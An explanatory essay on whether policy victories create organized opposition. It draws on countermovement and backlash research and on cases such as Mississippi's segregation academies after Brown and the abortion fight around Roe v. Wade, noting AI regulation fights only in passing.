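# Countermovements and backlash: does winning policy create organized opposition?

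## What do countermovement, backlash and thermostatic opinion mean?

When a political movement wins a change in law or policy, its opponents sometimes respond with a campaign of their own. In the 1970s, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, adopted an ordinance protecting gay people from discrimination. Religious conservatives organized to repeal it, and the singer Anita Bryant founded the group Save Our Children. Their organization then fought similar ordinances in cities across the country, as Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) recount in *Elite Mobilization*, a study of opposition to gay rights in the United States.

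Sociologists study such campaigns as countermovements. Political scientists more often speak of backlash, and some of them study thermostatic opinion, the public's tendency to want less of a policy as it gets more of it. All of this work matters to anyone who campaigns for a law, because winning may create the opposition that later undoes the win. That worry now extends to artificial intelligence. Some technology companies fought SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The European Union delayed parts of its AI Act after passing it. Opponents of state AI laws have campaigned in Washington for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

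A movement consists of people and organizations acting together over time to change policy or social practice. A countermovement is a sustained, organized effort to block or reverse an existing movement's aims. The sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg (1996, quoted in Brulle and Aronczyk's 2019 *Environmental Countermovements*) add that the two sides share many of the same concerns, make competing claims on the state, and vie for attention from the press and the public. A countermovement need not be centrally organized. Brulle and Aronczyk, for example, describe the opponents of climate action as loosely coordinated groups that work in different arenas and on different time horizons.

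Countermobilization is a broader term for gathering money, people and allies against a policy or movement. A trade association that hires lobbyists to defeat one bill and dismisses them afterwards has countermobilized without forming a countermovement. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because countermovements often represent businesses whose interests the original movement threatens.

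### Three processes that share a name

Scholars and journalists use "backlash" as a catch-all, as Bishin and colleagues complain, and often switch between its meanings without noticing. The term covers at least three processes, which leave different evidence and have different consequences for the side that won.

One kind of reaction is organized opposition, in which people who dislike a new policy form groups, raise money, hire lobbyists, file lawsuits and recruit candidates. The evidence for it is in budgets, donor lists, lobbying records and court filings. This organizing can happen without anyone changing their mind about the policy. It is called elite-led mobilization when leaders and organizations that already opposed the change start and fund the effort.

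Bishin and colleagues propose using campaign finance to identify elite-led mobilization. Anger that begins with ordinary voters should bring in many small donations, mostly from the place where the policy applies. An elite-led campaign should rely on a few large donations, often from other states, where national organizations have their headquarters. This test is better at showing who paid for a campaign than whether voters changed their views, since rich donors can fund a campaign that the public has also come to agree with.

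The public can also change its mind. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines backlash as "a large, negative, and enduring shift in opinion" against a policy or group, in response to an event that threatens the status quo. A more exact name for this is mass opinion backlash. To detect it, a researcher needs answers to an identically worded survey question from before the event and from well after it. A dip that disappears within a month does not qualify, and neither does a surge of activity among people who were already hostile, even though it may decide an election.

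Thermostatic opinion is easy to mistake for a change of mind. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, starts from the gap between the amount of policy that the public wants and the amount that it has, which he calls the relative preference. Suppose that the typical voter would like the regulation of some industry to stand at 60 on an imaginary scale, and that it now stands at 40. The relative preference is 20, in favor of more. A new law raises the level to 55, and the relative preference drops to 5. Demand for further regulation has fallen by three quarters, yet this voter likes regulation exactly as much as before and is closer to getting what they want. Only if lawmakers overshoot 60 does the voter start to want less regulation than there is. (Wlezien does not imagine that people carry such numbers in their heads. The model needs only that some people want more than others.)

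Now suppose the law raises the level to 55 and also angers the voter, whose preferred level falls from 60 to 45. The relative preference is now minus 10. A pollster who asks whether the government is doing "too much, too little, or about the right amount" would see demand for more fall in both stories, even though in the first the public's preferred level hasn't changed and policy has only moved closer to it. The pollster can tell the two apart only by asking about a fixed policy, such as whether the industry's products should need a safety license, both before and after the law.

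The consequences differ too. A movement whose supporters are satisfied may struggle to pass a second law, but its first law is fairly safe. A movement that has lost public support may lose the first law as well. A movement that faces new opposing organizations but no change in public opinion can win by organizing in response.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, defines policy backlash broadly, as occurring when a change in policy, or an attempt at one, "produces widely noticed resistance". The resistance can be voters punishing a party, spontaneous protest or a campaign led by elites. It can also serve causes of the left or of no particular side. Examples include union and environmentalist opposition to the North American Free Trade Agreement, and a 1970s consumer revolt against a federal rule that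 new cars should not start until the driver had buckled up.

In their 2020 study, Bishin and colleagues define backlash more narrowly, counting only reactions that begin with the mass public and appear as a lasting change in attitudes or behavior. They write that lawsuits, bills and recruitment drives by leaders who oppose a group's rights may be "highly consequential" but are not backlash.

How often researchers find a backlash depends largely on which of these definitions they use. Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy, published between 1960 and 2019, that used the word "backlash". The count peaked at 171 articles in 1964 and rose again in the 2010s, with 102 in 2017. The articles mostly concerned civil rights in the 1960s, but by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade and immigration. He concludes that the 2010s were a period of heightened countermobilization.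 Bishin and colleagues looked for changes in opinion after advances in gay rights and found none. Both results can be right, because a country can have a lot of visible resistance and very little opinion change. Patashnik's count also depends on how journalists use the word, and their loose use of it is part of what Bishin and colleagues object to. He offers the count only as a rough indicator.

The same sensitivity appears in much larger datasets. Xu (2026), in *Measuring climate backlash in Twitter and Reddit archives*, searched tens of millions of posts about climate for signs of resistance, once with a broad vocabulary that included ordinary words about cost and doubt, and once with explicit phrases such as "climate hoax". The narrower list sharply reduced the differences between the two platforms and reversed the sign of the result for Reddit submissions around the Paris Agreement. Neither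 list distinguishes posts that call climate change a hoax from posts that rebut the claim, so the study cannot settle which vocabulary is better. Its results show that a number for "backlash" means little unless readers know how backlash was identified.

Other scholars put the boundary somewhere in between. Patterson (2023), in *Backlash to Climate Policy*, requires an abrupt and forceful reaction by a significant number of actors who want to reverse a policy, often by means that break with normal procedure. SoRelle (2025), reviewing Patashnik's book *Countermobilization*, worries that his definition includes "run-of-the-mill politics". Political scientists have long expected people who bear concentrated costs to fight the policies that impose them, and SoRelle doubts that it helps much to call it backlash when patients organize against expensive health plans. She suggests reserving the word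 for people who fear a loss of status. That would include conservatives in North Carolina who fought legal protections for transgender people, since the protections imposed no material costs on them, but not a company that lobbies against a regulation because compliance is expensive.

Patterson, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy backlash*, reviewed the literature and found that researchers explain backlash in incompatible ways, including as reactionary behavior, interest-based countermobilization and ordinary politics. They still advise against settling on a single conception, because one episode can be ordinary and extraordinary at once. That seems right for describing an episode, where the broad word does little harm, but anyone making a causal claim has to specify whether organizations, opinions or the demand for further policy changed.

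### Why the cause is hard to establish

Opposition that follows a policy victory may have been developing already, so the victory may reveal it more than create it. According to Bishin and colleagues, the religious right grew out of a general alarm at social change, including laws against school segregation, and the fight over the Miami ordinance then gave it political form. They argue that the leaders of this opposition act whenever they can advance their goals, mostly out of public view, and become visible when the other side challenges the status quo.

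But evangelical leaders also discovered in these fights that opposing gay rights raised money and brought in supporters, which increased their political power. A win can therefore strengthen existing opponents even if it creates no new ones.

Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, in 1965, and conservatives did not try afterwards to repeal it or challenge its constitutionality. Opponents of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health coverage, kept fighting it for ten years. Both laws were large victories for public health coverage, so victory alone cannot explain the difference. Patashnik points to the political setting. Many Republicans in the 1960s accepted an active federal government, whereas polarized parties of nearly equal strength have strong reason to keep fighting after they lose. The two programs also differed in design,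 and comparing one pair of laws cannot separate the effect of design from that of polarization.

Laschever and Meyer (2021), in *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, followed the American gun control and gun rights movements from 1945 to 2015. The side with more stable revenue sustained its growth for longer, and the gun rights movement's finances made it far less dependent on attention-grabbing events. Because organizations with a steady income can grow both before and after a defeat, a larger budget the following year is weak evidence of a reaction to the defeat unless it departs from the earlier trend.

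Researchers interested in backlash naturally start with famous examples, which can make backlash seem more common than it is. If ten of a hundred new laws provoke a serious revolt, someone who studies only those ten will see revolt follow every victory and learn nothing about the other ninety. Political scientists call this selecting on the outcome, and laws that provoke no serious revolt may well be the majority. Utrecht University's *From pushback to progress* reports that Ksenia Anisimova, who studies public responses to binding climate measures such as carbon taxes, found that backlash against them is "quite uncommon" but can have a disproportionate effect when it occurs.

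Patashnik's book partly guards against the problem. As SoRelle notes, it also covers policies that drew no backlash, including the bailout of American savings and loan banks and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions. Bishin and colleagues concede that it is hard to list every potential case of backlash, so they chose one that the press had already called a classic example of mass anger and tested whether that description was accurate. This is a fair way to challenge an explanation, but it cannot show how often policies provoke backlash.

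Selection can also hide backlash. Patashnik observes that the threat of backlash alone can make politicians timid. If sponsors drop a bill because they expect a revolt, the revolt never happens, and a study of enacted laws will miss the case.

### Four questions for judging a case

Any claim that a victory produced its own opposition can be broken into four questions, which call for different evidence.

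1. Did opposition grow after the win, or after the first sign of one? The dates on which groups formed and money arrived matter here. A threat can be enough: Australians rallied against a carbon tax outside Parliament in Canberra in August 2011, before the tax had taken effect. But if opponents were spending heavily before the movement looked likely to win anything, its success cannot be what set them off.

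2. Would it have grown anyway? Nobody can observe the world in which the movement lost. The next best things are the opponents' own trend before the win, their activity on other issues, and similar places where no comparable law passed. General causes of growth, such as polarization or a boom in the industry concerned, need ruling out. So does the possibility that reporters simply began to pay attention.

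3. Did the public move? Here one needs repeated survey questions, and enough time to tell a lasting shift from a passing one. A fall in the share of people who want more regulation may be thermostatic. A fall in support for the law itself is more worrying for the winners. If neither has happened and opponents are nonetheless louder, elite-led mobilization becomes the likelier explanation.

4. Was the policy reversed? Often it is not. The Affordable Care Act survived its ten-year battle, and Patashnik stresses that dismantling existing programs remains difficult even in a polarized era. Carbon pricing in Australia and Canada fared worse: Logg-Scarvell (2025), in *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada*, traces how pressure from elites and from the grassroots together shut both countries' schemes down after a few years. Between survival and repeal lie delay, amendment, weak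 enforcement and preemption. The fair comparison in those cases is with the policy that existed before the win, since a law that opponents have cut in half may still leave the movement ahead of where it started.

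## Why would a victory create organized opponents?

The standard account comes from a 1996 article by Meyer and Staggenborg, who had studied the long American conflict over abortion. As *Strange Bedfellows* (Dorf and Tarrow, 2014) summarizes it, a countermovement tends to emerge when the original movement shows signs of success, some part of the population sees that success as a threat, and influential allies are available to help the opposition organize.

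*Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus 2011), a Czech review of three decades of this research, lists getting an issue onto the public agenda, attracting press attention and influencing legislation as "signs of success." Opponents may therefore organize before a law passes, and a researcher who dates the victory from the final vote would then place the cause after its effect.

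Zald (1979), in *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements*, gave two reasons why a movement's success leads people who already disliked its aims to organize. Success makes them more likely to lose unless they act, and it gives them something definite to act against. People who vaguely dislike a social trend often fail to organize because nothing they could do seems likely to change it, whereas they can try to stop a bill with a hearing date. Zald's example was abortion. Beliefs against it were old and well established in American institutions, but opponents formed an active countermovement only once reformers began to win.

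A movement also tends to provoke more opposition when it seems to threaten more. Meyer and Staggenborg expected narrow demands, such as protecting one stretch of forest, to provoke less opposition than demands that involve broad symbols like family or freedom. A movement can make itself seem more threatening by broadening its claims. The movement against domestic violence had wide public support, but a study by Jocelyn Crowley that Vidomus describes found that at one stage it portrayed all men going through a divorce as potential abusers. Fathers' rights groups then organized around the complaint that the movement had defined potential abusers too broadly.

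Allies matter because they bring money and access. Powerful people who feel threatened may decide that paying for an opposition could undo the victory. Mayer Zald and Bert Useem argued in 1987 that countermovements have less trouble finding resources than other movements because they often have ties to elites. They still need an ideology general enough to attract people with no direct stake in the fight.

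Mottl's 1980 model helps explain why opposition often becomes visible after a movement wins. In this model, opponents first work inside institutions, using elections and internal procedures to hold off the change. They turn to open protest only when the change looks inevitable, and to militant protest if open protest also fails. Opponents who can rely on a friendly committee chair don't need to hold rallies, but they have to organize in public once they lose that access.

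### Why partial success should provoke the most opposition

A partial victory provokes opposition because opponents have something to lose and still have a chance of saving it. According to Vidomus, researchers broadly accept Zald and Useem's claim that crushing victories produce no countermovement, because the losers see no hope of reversing them. Zald had already remarked in 1979 that mobilization on one side can spread despair on the other. A movement that is getting nowhere should also provoke little opposition, since it threatens nobody.

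Suppose a law would cost an industry $100 million and a campaign against it would cost $10 million.

- The movement is getting nowhere. The law has a 5 percent chance of taking effect, and a campaign could cut that to 1 percent. Four percent of $100 million is $4 million, so the campaign isn't worth its price.
- The law has passed one chamber of the legislature. A campaign could cut its chances from 60 percent to 30 percent, which saves the industry $30 million on average, three times what the campaign costs.
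- The law has passed by a landslide and the courts have upheld it. A campaign might lower its chance of survival from 98 percent to 95 percent. That is worth $3 million, and again the industry should stay at home.

Opponents organize when (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the law's chance of success if they do nothing, *q* is its chance if they campaign, *L* is their loss if it succeeds, and *C* is the cost of the campaign. Opposition is greatest when *p* is in the middle of its range, because a campaign can change the odds most there.

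By the same arithmetic, the theory should work best for opponents with moderate stakes or little money, and worst for rich ones facing enormous losses. If the law would cost the industry $1 billion, a $10 million campaign is worth $40 million while the movement is still making no progress, and $30 million after the landslide. Opponents with that much at stake should organize early and keep going after they lose. They would still have reason to spend most between those two points, but the movement's success would not have brought them into politics.

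There is little evidence on crushing victories, partly because they are rare. Public support may discourage opponents in the same way a landslide vote does. Meyer and Staggenborg pointed to American restrictions on smoking in public places, which had considerable support even among smokers. Although the tobacco industry tried to help start a countermovement, citizen opposition stayed weak and scattered.

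### How opposing movements shape each other

Once a countermovement exists, each side must respond to the other as well as to the government. Dorf and Tarrow consider Meyer and Staggenborg's most original point to be that each side becomes part of the other's political opportunity, meaning the features of the political setting that make organizing more or less likely to succeed. A win for one side changes where its opponents fight, how they fight and what they ask for.

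Zald compared opposing movements to nations at war. A movement may be strong on the streets but weak in court, just as a country may be stronger at sea and weaker on land. When one side loses in one arena, the conflict moves to another. After supporters of legal abortion won in the US Supreme Court, their opponents challenged the use of federal money to pay for abortions. The American system makes such moves easy because courts, Congress, the president and fifty state governments all have some power over policy.

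For that reason, Meyer and Staggenborg expected lasting conflicts between movements to be more common in federal countries, such as the United States, Canada and Germany, than in centralized ones like France. Samuel Peleg (2000) disputed this after studying Israel, where the settler movement Gush Emunim and its opponent Peace Now provoked each other for years under a unified national government. He concluded that deep social divisions matter more than whether state authority is divided. Both could be true, since a divided society has more people willing to fight, and they have more places to do it when authority is divided too.

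Peleg also doubted that either side can safely abandon an arena when it opens a new one. Meyer and Staggenborg had observed activists leaving an arena once allies there had taken up the cause and no longer needed their help. Vidomus thinks Peleg's criticism is somewhat unfair, because the two Israeli movements Peleg studied were evenly matched and neither had such allies in the state.

Opponents also learn to change their tactics. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen (1993) compared three campaigns against experiments on animals in which the protesters had similar resources and used similar tactics. The earliest campaign stopped the experiments completely. Later campaigns were less successful, and some of the targeted institutions continued their experiments. Jasper and Poulsen argue that the targets had begun to help each other. Their organizations shared information, coordinated replies to the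 press, and taught members to hide weak points and avoid the arrogant or clumsy responses that had helped earlier protesters. The government hardly intervened, so a change in official attitudes is an unlikely explanation. But with only three campaigns, differences between the institutions could explain part of the result.

Jasper and Poulsen describe a pattern in which a young movement wins quickly against unprepared targets and then cannot do so again. This differs from a backlash that undoes the original win. The animal experiments that the movement stopped first did not resume, but every later victory was harder to achieve.

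The stronger side tends to decide what the argument is about, while in a long stalemate the two sides don't address each other's claims. Robert Benford and Scott Hunt (2003) sorted the replies that a movement's opponents can make. Opponents can deny that the problem exists, blame it on a different cause, accept the problem but reject the remedy, or attack the character of the people raising it. Opponents of climate policy have used several of these replies. Some deny that the planet is warming, while others accept that it is and recommend deregulation and freer markets as the remedy.

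Opposition can also help the original movement. Meyer and Staggenborg thought that a countermovement could keep a movement from demobilizing after a win, because a visible enemy keeps supporters alert and gives them a reason to donate. But Tina Fetner (2001) found that this benefit was limited to the issues under attack, and that activists could not easily use the threat to advance the rest of their agenda.

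### Who pays, who can organize and where they can fight

Patashnik starts from the policy rather than from the movement, as Meyer and Staggenborg do. According to SoRelle's summary of his book, a sustained backlash needs motives, means and opportunities. A group must believe that it has something significant to lose, it must have the resources to fight, and the political system must give it somewhere to do so.

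Opponents' motives come mostly from how lawmakers design a policy. Patashnik lists features that tend to create them: costs that fall on a few people, a threat to the standing of those attached to existing arrangements, benefits for people whom others consider undeserving, and a poor fit with what voters want. Concentrated costs matter because they make it easier to organize. The campaign described above costs $10 million and saves its backers $30 million. If four firms would bear the whole cost of the law, each stands to save $7.5 million, and they only have to agree on how to split the campaign's cost. If the law's cost were spread across a million customers, each would stand to save $30, and nearly all of them would leave the work to somebody else.

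How long an opponent can keep fighting depends on its resources. Laschever and Meyer found that both sides of the gun debate grew during policy fights and after events that drew public attention, but the gun rights movement's finances were steadier afterwards. These findings count against earlier theory, which assumed that opposing movements were roughly symmetrical. The same victory could provoke decades of activity from a rich opponent but only a short burst from a poor one.

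Opportunities in this scheme are much like those Meyer and Staggenborg described: influential allies, divisions among elites, and many places to contest a decision. Groups that lose before one set of officials can "shop" for others who are easier to persuade. Patashnik also argues that policy achievements came to look provisional as the federal government took on more responsibilities. This weakens the claim that crushing victories make opponents despair, because few victories are big enough to do so if the next election could undo almost any law.

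SoRelle notes that these conditions resemble the ones Sidney Tarrow proposed in 1994 for protest in general. But Patashnik's version has a different practical implication from Meyer and Staggenborg's. If success itself provokes opposition, as in their account, a movement can avoid a reaction only by winning less or by winning overwhelmingly. Patashnik's emphasis on the distribution of costs implies that lawmakers can reduce the opposition, for example by spreading the costs or compensating the people who bear them. The book's cases without a backlash, which include the deregulation of air traffic control, support the idea that policy design matters, but they are too few to show how much.

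Opponents who lose may also change the subject. Vesla Weaver's 2007 article *Frontlash*, on American crime policy in the 1960s and 1970s, argues that politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights laws put crime on the national agenda and pressed for harsher punishment. Weaver uses "frontlash" to mean that defeated groups regain the initiative by opening a new issue. This goes further than a change of venue because the losers stop contesting the original policy. Anyone who checked only whether Congress had repealed the civil rights laws would conclude that the opposition had faded. Weaver also argues that backlash isn't automatic, since many threatening policies provoke no reaction, and Patashnik agrees.

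Defeat can leave a group stronger. Matthew Lacombe's *Post-Loss Power-Building* (2021) examines how losing a policy fight can reinforce members' shared identity and their readiness to act together. Defeat can also weaken a group. Zald pointed out that a winning movement often gains the support of the authorities, which leaves its opponents with less official backing and less legitimacy. Which effect is larger probably depends on the resources the group had before it lost. A group with loyal members and a steady income can use a defeat to raise money, while one that relied on allies in office may have little left.

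### Is an industry defending its profits a countermovement?

Much of this sounds like ordinary lobbying, which is why SoRelle would reserve the word "backlash" for people who fear a loss of status.

Patashnik had argued for a broad approach before her review appeared. Research on policy feedback, or how enacted policies affect later politics, developed around popular programs such as Social Security and focused on how policies create their own supporters. He wants scholars to give equal attention to policies that create their own opponents. For that purpose, it matters little whether opponents fear for their income or their status, since either kind can frighten lawmakers or gradually weaken a law. Interest-group theory also explains more about who will fight than about when they will start or whether they will continue after the law passes.

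This is a good reason to study the two kinds of opponent together, though it doesn't show that they behave alike. A company that objects to a law's cost may stop opposing it if lawmakers reduce the cost. People who feel that a law has lowered their standing are harder to satisfy, because the law itself offends them. SoRelle acknowledges that some cases involve both grievances. When the Internal Revenue Service denied tax exemptions to private religious schools, it threatened both their finances and their supporters' place in society.

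The word "countermovement" raises the same difficulty. The sociologist Richard Gale argued in 1986 that countermovements usually represent threatened businesses, which would make an industry defending its profits the normal case. Meyer and Staggenborg were more careful, and allowed that opposition backed by elites may be a pressure group rather than a countermovement. Zald thought this described the supporters of nuclear power in the 1970s, who had one or two trade associations and a great deal of technical expertise. He found it hard to imagine them marching on Washington, as their opponents had.

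Energy companies opposed climate policy in the United States, but so did many people who did not sell oil. Brulle and Aronczyk trace part of this opposition to ranchers and miners in the western states who resented federal limits on the use of public land. Their cause grew into the Wise Use movement, which had about 200 member groups in 1988 and more than 1,500 by 1995. Another part came from conservative foundations and nearly 100 think tanks, whose supporters believed climate policy would let the government take over the economy.

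A pressure group and a countermovement would respond differently if lawmakers exempted the companies concerned. The pressure group would have what it wanted, but the countermovement would carry on because many of its members oppose the policy itself.

Some organizations fall between the two. In 1973 the public relations executive E. Bruce Harrison set up the National Environmental Development Association, a coalition of contractors, corporations and labor unions. According to Brulle and Aronczyk, it served as the umbrella for campaigns to soften particular federal environmental laws over the next thirty years. Its members had material reasons for joining, and a generous enough exemption might have satisfied any one of them. But the association's work against another movement's aims was organized and sustained, which makes it part of a countermovement on the usual definition.

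Companies can also deliberately hide their support for opposition groups. Zald and Useem expected businesses that answer to shareholders to avoid disruptive protest, but they noted that a sponsor can back a loose network of groups while publicly keeping its distance. Vidomus notes that industry lobbies often create front groups to do this. An outsider therefore can't tell just by looking at the crowd at a rally whether a company's money or the participants' own convictions brought it together.

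### What would count against the theory

The theory can fit nearly any outcome if researchers apply it loosely. Sociologists have complained since the 1990s that "political opportunity" tends to cover every feature of a movement's surroundings. A researcher can almost always find some earlier sign of success and some influential ally when a countermovement appears, and can conclude that the opportunities were closed when none does. To avoid this, researchers have to say beforehand what would prove the theory wrong.

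Dorf and Tarrow argue that opponents of same-sex marriage in the United States organized before there was a victory to oppose. Until about the mid-1990s, marriage was not a high priority for gay rights organizations, partly because they feared overreaching. Religious conservatives campaigned against it anyway, and in 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act. According to Dorf and Tarrow, same-sex couples pushed reluctant gay rights organizations into a serious campaign for marriage only after this. They call the conservatives' move anticipatory countermobilization because it came before there was any realistic prospect that courts or politicians would recognize such marriages.

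Their new evidence consists of interviews with ten leading gay rights advocates in 2012. These interviews are better evidence of why gay rights groups took up marriage than of what had motivated the conservatives sixteen years earlier. The conservatives had also seen some signs that the gay rights movement was succeeding. Cities had passed laws against discrimination, which religious activists described as a first step toward same-sex marriage, and three couples had sued the state of Hawaii in 1991 for the right to marry. A defender of Meyer and Staggenborg could count these as enough success, but if a lawsuit that nobody has yet won is a success, almost every movement has one, and the theory loses most of its content.

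A stricter test is to compare cases where a movement has won with cases where it has lost. If opposing groups grow just as fast in both, the movement's victories are not causing the growth. Laschever and Meyer's finding that both sides expand during policy fights slightly supports this possibility, since it suggests that the fight itself attracts money and members, whoever is ahead. The explanation based on partial success could also be wrong. If opposition kept rising as victories became more complete, that would suggest that anger or loss of status drives opponents more than a calculation of their chances does.

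Some electoral evidence supports the theory. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* examined the 2010 US Senate elections, when the conservative Tea Party movement was holding rallies around the country. Democratic voting increased most in counties with many rallies. The proposed explanation is that rallies signaled a possible Tea Party victory, which opposing organizations then persuaded voters to see as a threat. Another possible explanation is that activists chose to rally in places where both parties were already working hard.

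Other critics reject the idea of a fixed sequence in which one movement forms first and then produces its opposite. *Mouvement/contre-mouvement*, a call for papers from AISLF, an association of French-speaking sociologists, reports that some researchers find this approach mechanical. Peleg similarly argued that the two sides swap roles as a conflict develops. Meyer and Staggenborg themselves preferred the term "opposing movements" once a conflict had gone on for some time.

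In a long conflict, who provoked whom can depend on where the story starts. The campaign for same-sex marriage looks like a reaction to the Defense of Marriage Act if the story starts in 1996, but the act itself looks like a reaction to gay rights if it starts with the first city ordinances. Researchers can fairly test whether a victory created its opponents only if they choose the starting event before looking at when the opponents organized.

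## What happened after earlier movements won?

Patashnik's count of *New York Times* articles that used the word "backlash" is the broadest record of American reactions to policy change. Five years (1964, 1966, 2016, 2017 and 2019) account for 29 percent of the sixty-year total. All five fall around either the major civil rights laws or Donald Trump's first term.

In *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), an episode of Brown University's podcast Trending Globally, Patashnik said he doubted that backlash is more intense now than in the 1960s, but he thinks it has spread from civil rights to most of domestic policy.

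Conservatives were the ones resisting in the vast majority of the backlashes Patashnik coded. This is weak evidence that conservatives are quicker to fight because, as he points out, most policy changes expand what government does. Governments also rarely eliminate programs, so the people with something to resist are usually on the right. Liberals have fought back more often as conservatives gained the power to change policy, as when Republicans tried to restructure Medicare and privatize Social Security.

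The count has limits beyond journalists' loose use of the word. It can include dozens of articles about a single fight. It also ignores how many policies Congress and the states adopted each year, so it can't show how likely a given law is to meet a backlash. And it misses opposition that reporters describe in other words. None of the five busiest years falls in the 1970s, when American companies built a large lobbying force after a wave of new regulation. To learn who organized, when, and what they gained, one has to look at particular fights.

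### School desegregation in Mississippi

In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. White Mississippians responded by founding the Citizens' Councils. *Movement–Countermovement Dynamics and the Emergence of New Institutions* (Andrews 2002) follows the Councils through the next two decades. When Black residents of five towns petitioned for desegregation, the Councils published the signers' names in full-page newspaper advertisements, and white employers fired people who had signed. Very little changed in the schools for fifteen years. Even in the late 1960s, under plans that let parents choose a school, 88 percent of Black students attended all-Black schools.

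In October 1969, the Supreme Court ended the delay with *Alexander v. Holmes County*, which required thirty Mississippi districts to desegregate in the middle of the school year. Within ten months, 146 of the state's 148 districts had adopted new plans. Enrollment in all-white private academies nearly quadrupled that year and almost doubled the next. By the fall of 1970, the academies taught just under a fifth of the state's white students.

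White parents could move their children to private schools quickly because they had help. In the town of Canton, families spent part of their Christmas break turning a former tent factory into a school. Banks made loans, Baptist churches organized academies, and the state legislature paid $240 a year toward each private student's tuition. Some student bodies moved together, taking their team, mascot and school newspaper. By the mid-1960s, the Citizens' Councils' newsletter was already running articles on how to start a private school, and a statewide association of such schools first met in 1968, the year before the ruling.

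Andrews then compared 81 counties to see where the academies grew largest. Enrollment was higher in counties that the *Alexander* order covered and in those where Black children made up more of the school-age population. It was also higher where the Citizens' Councils had been present in 1956, where the Ku Klux Klan had been present in 1964, and where more volunteers had worked in Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign that brought college students to Mississippi. White families' incomes made no detectable difference, even though starting a school is expensive. Andrews concludes that white residents were responding to the civil rights movement's local strength as well as to the courts.

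The first two relationships are strong. The other three are less certain, because they are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, and would narrowly miss significance on the more usual two-sided test. The effect of the court order is also hard to isolate. A district came under *Alexander* because somebody had sued it, and lawyers may have picked districts where white resistance was already fierce. Andrews adds that federal agencies worked together more in these counties than elsewhere, so the courts alone did not produce the difference. Still, this episode offers some of the best evidence that a victory caused new opposing organizations to form, because the statewide jump in enrollment came just when desegregation became unavoidable and was far larger than the slow growth before it.

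The episode also suggests that a crushing defeat does not always leave opponents too discouraged to act. A teacher in Canton said that white residents had decided "the battle with the Federal Government is over" and that they could either accept integration or pay tuition. They had given up on reversing the ruling and put their effort into private schools, which the ruling did not cover.

In *Southern Academies*, Graves Williamson and Withrow (2025) identified more than 650 such academies in seven southeastern states. They compared changes in places where an academy opened with changes in places that had none, accounting for the date of any desegregation order. After an academy opened, white enrollment in public schools fell by about 31 percent in Alabama and Louisiana, the two states that recorded enrollment by race. State funding for the affected public schools fell by 10 percent and local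 funding by 8 percent, but because total enrollment fell by about as much, spending per student did not drop.

The opening of an academy had no detectable effect on how much education Black students completed or whether they later had jobs. White children who were six when an academy opened nearby were two percentage points less likely to finish high school and three points less likely to enter college. Some of that harm probably came from the academies themselves, which the state often did not monitor, and some from their effect on the public schools. The academies therefore reversed part of the integration that the movement had won, but Black students kept their access to better-funded schools, and much of the harm fell on the white families who resisted.

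In the lecture *Courts, Social Change, and Political Backlash*, the legal historian Klarman (2011) describes how opponents of *Brown* overreached and eventually helped the civil rights movement win more than the Court had given it. In the first years after the decision, Black voter registration in Mississippi fell from 22,000 to 8,000, and southern politicians competed to be the most extreme segregationist. Their defiance encouraged violence against peaceful demonstrators, and when television showed that violence to the rest of the country, northern opinion shifted in favor of the civil rights laws of the 1960s.

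### Abortion before and after *Roe v. Wade*

Klarman gives a similar account of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion. The ruling struck down the laws of 46 states, according to Harvard Law School's *Backlash from Roe v. Wade continues to shape public discourse, says Klarman* (2013), and Klarman says it generated the right-to-life movement. In his view, the justices passed up a compromise that most voters would have accepted. About 60 percent of the public wanted to leave the decision to a woman and her doctor in the first three months of pregnancy, but only 28 percent did in the next three. *Roe* protected abortion in both periods, although Justice Harry Blackmun's first draft had protected it only in the first.

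Klarman also thinks court decisions are unusually likely to provoke people. They make the front page, while a dozen quiet changes in state law may not. They also encourage the winners to demand things they would not otherwise have prioritized. Opponents may also care far more about the issue than most of the people who agree with the court.

Greenhouse and Siegel (2011), in *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade*, show that opponents of abortion reform had organized nationally six years before *Roe*, which doesn't fit the claim that the ruling started the conflict. Between 1967 and 1970 twelve states began to allow abortion in limited circumstances, such as rape or danger to the woman's health, and another four allowed it without restriction early in pregnancy. In April 1967 the Catholic bishops noted that the number of states with reform campaigns had risen from 12 to 31 since the previous September.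 They set aside $50,000 for a national effort against reform, and part of the money went to organizing what became the National Right to Life Committee.

Abortion reform then stalled. Bills failed in twelve states in 1971 and 1972, although a Gallup poll in the summer of 1972 found that 64 percent of Americans wanted to leave the decision to a woman and her doctor. In Michigan, opponents hired an agency to run $250,000 of radio and television advertising, and voters rejected a proposal to liberalize the law. New York's legislature voted to restore the ban it had lifted two years before, but the governor vetoed the bill.

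The Republican Party had also seen a chance to use abortion to win over Catholics, who usually voted Democratic. In March 1971 Patrick Buchanan, an adviser to President Richard Nixon, described abortion as "a gut issue with Catholics". A week later Nixon reversed a rule that had let military hospitals perform abortions regardless of state law. During the 1972 campaign Republicans tried to tie his opponent, George McGovern, to "acid, amnesty and abortion", although by then McGovern and Nixon held much the same position on abortion.

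*Roe* does not seem to have polarized the parties by itself, because they did not divide over abortion until years later. Nixon told his aides to keep out of the case. Republicans in Congress did not begin voting against abortion at a higher rate than Democrats until 1979, and ordinary Republicans did not become more opposed to it than ordinary Democrats until the late 1980s. In the meantime, conservative organizers had recruited evangelical Protestants. One of them, Paul Weyrich, later insisted that evangelicals first entered politics because the federal government tried to deny tax exemptions to Christian schools that did not integrate, not because of abortion. Weyrich was describing his own work years afterwards, so his account should be treated with some caution. But if he was right, the fight over segregated private schools helped assemble the coalition that later opposed *Roe*.

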